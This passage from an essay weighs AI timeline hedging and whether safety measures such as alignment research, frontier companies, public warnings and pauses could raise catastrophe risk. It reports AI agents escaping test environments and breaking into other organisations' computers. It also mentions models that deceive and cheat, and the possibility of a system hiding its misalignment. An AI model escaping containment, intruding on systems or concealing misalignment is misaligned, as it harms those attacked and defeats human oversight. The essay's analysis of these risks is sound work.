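The claim is convincing for much technical research. A method for detecting deception in current AI systems will probably teach researchers something even if later systems are different, and if it doesn't, they have only wasted their effort. The claim is less convincing for politics and public argument. A warning with a date on it or a favour to a particular government may turn out badly if timelines prove long, because its value depends on what happens in the next few years. Greenblatt offers a general impression and has not published a tally of cases, so an advocate of a specific policy can't rely on it.

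Delaney offers another reply, based on *option value*, the benefit of being able to change plans later. It is easier to move from a short-timeline plan to a long-timeline one than the reverse, because people have time to make a new plan only if they learn that AI is coming late.

This argument depends on people getting evidence in time to switch, and Ord doubts that we will resolve the uncertainty before the events are upon us. That doubt supports Delaney, though. If 2030 passes without transformative AI, everyone will know that the shortest timelines were wrong and can change plans then, but those who waited for proof that AI was coming early might get it only when it was too late to act.

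Delaney makes an exception for work that has to grow year by year, such as building a community, because nobody can rush it at the end. Suppose a person has ten years but spends the first two on a short-timeline plan. A project that produces the same amount each year loses 20% of its output. A community that grows by 25% a year ends up at about 6 times its starting size instead of 9.3 times, a loss of 36%. If it could have doubled every year, the loss would be 75%.

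Option value also disappears if the first plan does lasting damage. A movement that has lost public trust can't simply switch to a plan that needs it, the way a researcher can drop one project and start another. The argument is therefore a much better reply to concerns about missed gains than to concerns about the harms described above.

### Hedging and betting

Ord recommends *hedging*, which means giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for them. *Betting* means treating short timelines as the only ones worth planning for. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more than they do. Professionals working on the AI transition hedge strongly, and Ord suspects some of them have started to bet, although it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

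A simple model shows how large a hedge should be. Assume that each doubling of effort on either problem adds the same amount of good, and that leverage is three times as great on short timelines. The best share of effort for short timelines is then

(p × 3) / (p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1).

Suppose short timelines have a 25% probability, and work aimed at them has three times the leverage of work aimed at long ones. The share of people who should work on short timelines is then (3 × 0.25) / (3 × 0.25 + 0.75), or one half, compared with 25% if leverage were equal. A movement should still keep the other half on long timelines, because the first people to work on a neglected problem achieve more than the last ones to join a crowded one.

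It is less clear that each person should divide their own time. The commenter under Campos's post called it indefensible to plan around "a timeline" instead of a distribution. The commenter pointed out that moving a median by two years changes the probability that AGI arrives by any given date by only a few percentage points, so it should rarely change a whole strategy. Campos agreed that large funders should consider their full distribution, and wanted them to pay for some work that helps only on long timelines, such as building AI safety in China. But Campos thought that optimising for every date would demand too much of individuals, or even single organisations, and that they should instead choose a year by which they want to have solved their part of the problem.

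Campos is right about projects that can't be divided. Half a PhD and half a policy campaign may be worth less than either one complete. If the model calls for an even split, a hundred people can put fifty on each project. Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI developers and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and secondary-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same credences. For people in general, Delaney tentatively recommends planning for an arrival date at about the 30th percentile of the distribution.

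This division of labour protects a movement against missed gains, because the people working on long timelines will have made progress if AI comes late. It doesn't protect the movement against harms that everyone shares. If the fifty people working on short timelines persuade the public that the case for AI safety depends on a disaster in 2027, the public will stop listening to the other fifty too when 2027 passes without one. An individual may therefore ignore long timelines when choosing what to work on, but should still consider them when an act could damage other people's work.

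### Which actions pass

A reader of Delaney's essay suggested roughly rating specific actions under different timelines to find those that do well under all of them. Clark had already drawn up part of such a list, calling some actions "no regret" because they help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040. They include building up independent testing of AI systems, helping governments monitor how AI affects the economy, and investing more in the security of leading developers. Clark doubts that these would be enough if powerful AI arrived very soon.

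The table applies the threshold with p at 25%. The verdicts are judgements, since nobody has measured the harms.

| Action | What happens if AI comes late | Verdict at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and economic monitoring | They remain useful | Passes |
| Safety research on current AI systems | Some of it becomes obsolete | Passes |
| Publishing a range of dates with probabilities | Little damage to credibility | Passes |
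| Mandatory testing before release | Delay and possible backlash, but legislators can amend the law | Probably passes |
| Extreme security at AI companies | Staff resent it and companies may abandon it | Passes only if it is easy to relax and restore |
| Chip export controls | China may have a stronger chip industry | Unclear |
| Staking a movement's reputation on one year | People ignore later warnings | Fails |
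| Giving up principles for influence with one government | Its successors distrust the cause | Usually fails |
| Public high-variance plays | They endanger work that was on course to succeed | Fails |

The actions that fail do so for different reasons, so a higher probability of short timelines would strengthen the case for some more than others. Forecasters who name a single year could get most of the benefit by publishing a range instead, so naming a single year would be a poor choice even if short timelines had a 50% probability. The high-variance campaign in the earlier example would break even at 50% and pass at 60%. Whether export controls pass depends on how quickly China would have built its industry without them, which can't be inferred from any AI forecast.

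People can also prepare some of these actions without carrying them out. A company could write and rehearse an extreme security plan now, at modest cost, and put it into effect when its systems reach an agreed level of capability. If timelines proved long, the staff would have lost a few days to drills. But the agreed level must be low enough to leave time for the plan to work, and if AI research is speeding itself up, the time between a clear signal and the danger may be very short.

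## AI safety measures that might raise the risk they are meant to lower

Some AI safety measures could make a catastrophe more likely, whether AI arrives early or late. Anyone deciding whether to work on safety therefore has to estimate how likely their work is to help or do harm.

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* argues that whether something is a Pascal's mugging depends only on one's chance of making a difference, not on p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. In its example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a mugging because the chance that the stranger can change the outcome is minuscule. The paper argues that AI is different, because most readers are at most about four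 introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company.

A reader replied that the stranger in the story either helps or does nothing, whereas safety work might cause the catastrophe. The reader added that most people in the field think some respected projects are raising the risk, but they disagree about which ones. The author agreed that the chance of causing a catastrophe has to count too.

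The possible harm and benefit are equally large here without any special assumption, because the catastrophe a person might cause is the same one they might avert. Suppose a career has a 100 in a million chance of changing whether the catastrophe happens. If 60 of those 100 chances are of preventing it and 40 are of causing it, the career lowers the risk by 20 in a million. If the split is 51 to 49, it lowers the risk by 2 in a million. With eight billion lives at stake, that saves 16,000 lives in expectation, but a split of 49 to 51 would add 16,000 expected deaths.

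Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, thinks the odds are even closer than 51 to 49, because people tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are. Schmied (2026) quotes his remark in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* and estimates about a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, though Schmied holds this estimate very loosely.

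Another reader of the coin story argued that tiny contributions can add up to a large one. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by 10 in a million, together they lower it by 10 percentage points. But they would raise it by just as much if each person's effect went the other way, so we have to look at how particular measures work to tell whether they raise or lower the risk.

### Alignment techniques that make AI more useful

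Alignment research, which tries to prevent misaligned goals, should make people less likely to lose control of very capable systems.

*Guardrails vs goal-directedness in AI alignment* quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks practical alignment work also speeds up AI development. In his view, it makes current systems more attractive to customers, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments, which helps companies build stronger systems sooner.

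The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Researchers first presented RLHF as an alignment method, but *Alignment and capabilities* reports the impression that it also made models significantly more capable. Schmied reports the same worry today about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and about tests of what models can do.

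Events in 2026 support part of Nielsen's argument. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Better alignment techniques would presumably have shortened the delay.

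One reason to doubt that this effect outweighs the benefit is that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. If there are 1,000 alignment researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers, one more alignment researcher adds 0.1% to the alignment effort. Even if this person also contributes as much to capabilities as a full-time capabilities researcher, they add only 0.002% to the capabilities effort. The two effects cancel only if a 1% increase in capabilities work does 50 times as much harm as a 1% increase in alignment work does good. An unusually useful technique such as RLHF could contribute much more to capabilities than one person's share, so this argument applies better to typical projects than to the most successful ones.

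Alignment work could also backfire by making a company willing to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will accept up to a 10% risk of catastrophe. Releasing its new system would carry a 15% risk, so the company keeps it in the laboratory. Researchers then reduce the risk to 9%, and the company releases it. If the system would have been harmless in the laboratory, their work has raised the risk from zero to 9%. But if the company had been willing to accept a 20% risk, the same work would have lowered the risk from 15% to 9%. OpenAI's cancelled release shows that companies sometimes hold a system back, but a competitor may soon release something similar.

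*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that, without regulation, cautious companies adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. It adds that this lead then grows, because more capable systems attract more investment and help build their successors.

This conflicts with Nielsen's argument, because a technique cannot both speed up and slow down the company that uses it. OpenAI's lost months suggest that neglecting safety can be slower than attending to it. The second argument allows for this, but it also includes the possibility that a more advanced system might hide its misalignment until it was too late, in which case a reckless company would not suffer such setbacks.

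The commercial effect of safety work also depends on the type of technique. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions better, but few will pay extra for an emergency shutdown mechanism.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, also gives direct evidence that alignment research can make progress. It describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. AI agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

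The same kind of AI can speed up capabilities research. On a test of making a small model's training code run faster, Anthropic's models achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. As AI takes over more research, the balance between safety and capabilities will depend heavily on how companies divide their computing power between the two.

### Safety-minded frontier companies

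People worried about AI have founded or joined *frontier companies*, which build the most capable systems, in the hope of making the whole industry safer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the intended mechanism a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and will copy its responsible practices to compete for staff. He asks candidates who join because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

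Building a leading AI company for the sake of safety can backfire because another strong competitor makes everyone move faster. Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over others if it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The history gives some reason for concern. Schmied notes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 discussion of an Anthropic model, Amodei had given the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic was committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made this a firm public commitment, and in June 2026 Schmied wrote that the company had taken the lead. That month, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though it thinks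 this overstates the productivity gain.

On the other side, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, advocated similar steps across the industry. This is what the Race to the Top predicts, but governments and companies might have acted without Anthropic's example, because the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed them that summer. The evidence about job candidates comes from the head of the company whose strategy it supports.

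We can judge the founding of such a company only by comparing the present industry with one in which it never existed. Its researchers might have gone to competitors and made them more careful, or the competitors might have faced less pressure and spent longer on each model. Nobody has good evidence about how large either effect would have been.

Someone deciding whether to *join* a frontier company has an easier comparison, because the company will exist either way. If safety research there does more harm than good, these companies should spend less on safety, and that is hard to believe without strong evidence. A more plausible worry is that the work merely improves the company's image. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Schmied's list, considers this the most significant danger and accuses Anthropic of using idealistic young recruits for this purpose. A candidate can partly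 check this by asking whether the safety team has ever delayed a release.

### Warnings that attract newcomers

People who warn about AI hope that developers will take more care and governments will regulate them. But listeners might remember only how powerful AI could become and decide to build it themselves.

The risk that warnings about advanced AI would speed up its development was a significant concern when few people took the technology seriously. In 2008, Yudkowsky was already writing about it at length, and his readers included many talented people who could have gone on to build it. Even in 2022, the most expensive training runs probably cost no more than about $200 million, so a government that responded to a warning with a $50 billion programme would have transformed the field.

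By 2026, far fewer powerful people were left to alert. Companies were already spending enormous sums on AI, and the governments of the United States and China both knew what was at stake, so another warning is unlikely to bring in a developer who would otherwise have stayed out. The benefits of warning have not shrunk similarly, because governments have only begun to decide how to regulate frontier AI.

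A warning can still intensify a race that governments have already joined. After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who regard both positions as attempts to contain China.

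These reactions are weak evidence of backfire, since American politicians were talking about staying ahead of China long before Amodei's essay, and a Chinese state newspaper would probably have been suspicious of any American proposal. Other responses were more encouraging, as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call to slow down, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks Congress and the administration could soon be willing to restrain AI even without a deal with China.

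Whether a warning about AI makes governments hurry to build it probably depends on which danger the warning emphasises. No government gains by being first to build AI that might escape everyone's control, but a government has a reason to hurry if a rival might use AI to dominate the world. Amodei's essays contain both warnings, since he also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

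A commenter on Schmied's list adds the risk that some people will conclude that only violence can prevent a catastrophe. Advocates can reduce this risk by condemning violence, without saying any less about the dangers of AI.

### Pauses and stored computing power

A pause is meant to give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to make rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of that period's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He favours slowing down but still opposes a complete stop.

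A pause could backfire by creating an *overhang*. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses this word for how much more capable leading companies could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computing power for training. If chips keep improving and accumulating during a pause, the companies can train much larger models as soon as it ends.

The danger of a pause in AI development depends on whether progress afterwards resumes at its old rate or catches up with the old trend. Suppose the pause lasts two years. If progress resumes at the old rate, everything afterwards happens two years later. If it catches up within six months, companies make two and a half years of progress in those six months, which is five times the usual speed. Researchers would have gained two years to study current models but would have very little time to study the new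 ones.

There is little historical evidence for such jumps. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looks for precedents and finds none. A discussion under the article covered warships, which treaties limited between the world wars. Total tonnage seems to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for those of the other great powers.

AI may be unlike most of these technologies. According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, progress in a technology usually depends on research into it, which a ban would stop. Progress in AI may depend more on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

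Construction times affect how much computing power builds up during a pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that Meta's Hyperion data centre will take four or five. A one-year pause would therefore do little to stop chips and buildings already on order. A much longer pause might discourage new orders, but companies would still need chips to run existing models for customers, and could switch many of those chips to training once the pause ended.

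Ideas can accumulate as well as chips. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, models several ways of slowing AI down:

| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| New models wait 60–90 days before helping to build their successors | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
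| New models wait 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers would keep improving their methods and make up almost all the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The waiting periods work better because they slow the research itself. All these figures are uncertain medians from a single model.

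A pause could also give the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic says that one company stopping alone would change who was in front but achieve little else. It would be willing to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust rules might also prevent companies from coordinating a pause.

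For countries, computing power may matter more than a lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. This might let the American company do research 1.9 times as fast, so it could cut its speed almost in half and still keep up. The argument supports slowing down rather than stopping, and it depends on export controls remaining effective. It also fails if China can steal the models, but then rushing ahead would not protect the American lead either.

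Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and, if the talks fail, resume as slowly as it can without falling behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead could last without an agreement. Leicht objects that stopping and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, and recommends preparing several controls. One of them, a limit on how much progress companies may make at a time, would directly address a jump in progress after a pause.

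### Classifying the measures

The table classifies each measure as *symmetric*, *asymmetric* or, where complex cluelessness applies, *unweighable*. These classifications are judgements based on the evidence available in December 2026.

| Measure | Class | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Asymmetric, in favour | Companies repeatedly use new techniques to release systems sooner, with no reduction in risk |
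| Founding a safety-minded frontier company | Unweighable | Competitors copy its costly practices before a law or an accident forces them to, or they speed up in response to its releases |
| Public warnings | Asymmetric, in favour | A government starts a crash programme because of them |
| A pause by one company or country | Unweighable | Competitors close the gap when a leader slows down, or they slow down too |
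| A verified international slowdown with a speed limit afterwards | Asymmetric, in favour | Inspectors fail to find secret training runs in realistic trials |

If we cannot tell whether a safety-minded company at the frontier lowers the risk, we also cannot tell whether its withdrawal would raise it. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally assumes that its competitors would be worse leaders, while the argument for pausing assumes that they would slow down if they were no longer chasing Anthropic.

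Each measure helps by one mechanism and does harm by another, so none is symmetric as a whole, but some of their side effects are. Karnofsky gives the example of someone who does great safety work but annoys one important person, which might be "the reason we all go extinct". The same researcher might instead charm that person at a crucial moment. For someone with ordinary manners, these possibilities cancel in expectation, like the delays caused by helping the old lady across the road.

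### Harm by an unknown route

A critic might claim that any safety research will doom humanity by some route nobody can describe. This is a mirror hypothesis with the largest possible stake, and nobody can prove it false.

Like the demon who punishes donors, it cancels little because it has an equally good counterpart, that *neglecting* safety research will doom humanity by some unknown route. Suppose the known mechanisms give a career a net benefit of 10 in a million, and each unknown route has a probability of 5 in a million. The total is

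10 − 5 + 5 = 10 in a million.

Raising both unknown probabilities to 500 in a million would not change the total. To reduce the total, the critic needs evidence that favours one unknown route over the other.

Schmied's list of ways safety work could backfire is probably incomplete, but that doesn't necessarily show that unknown harms are more likely than unknown benefits. Schmied was looking for downsides, and a search for unexpected benefits might have produced a list just as long. Even if the list raised the probability of unknown harm from 5 to 6 in a million and left the probability of unknown benefit at 5 in a million, the career would still have a net benefit of 9 in a million.

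DiGiovanni raised a harder problem in the comments on the list. Schmied had set aside the possibility that our world is a simulation and our actions matter mostly through their effects on whoever runs it, finding it hard to imagine why a good outcome here would be bad for them. DiGiovanni replied that the effects we can imagine are a tiny, biased sample of those that matter, so we cannot assume the rest resemble them. Schmied still thought people could make reasonable guesses about the simulators' intentions.

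If DiGiovanni is right, we cannot weigh the overall value of safety research or of abandoning it, so the critic still has no reason to prefer abandoning it.
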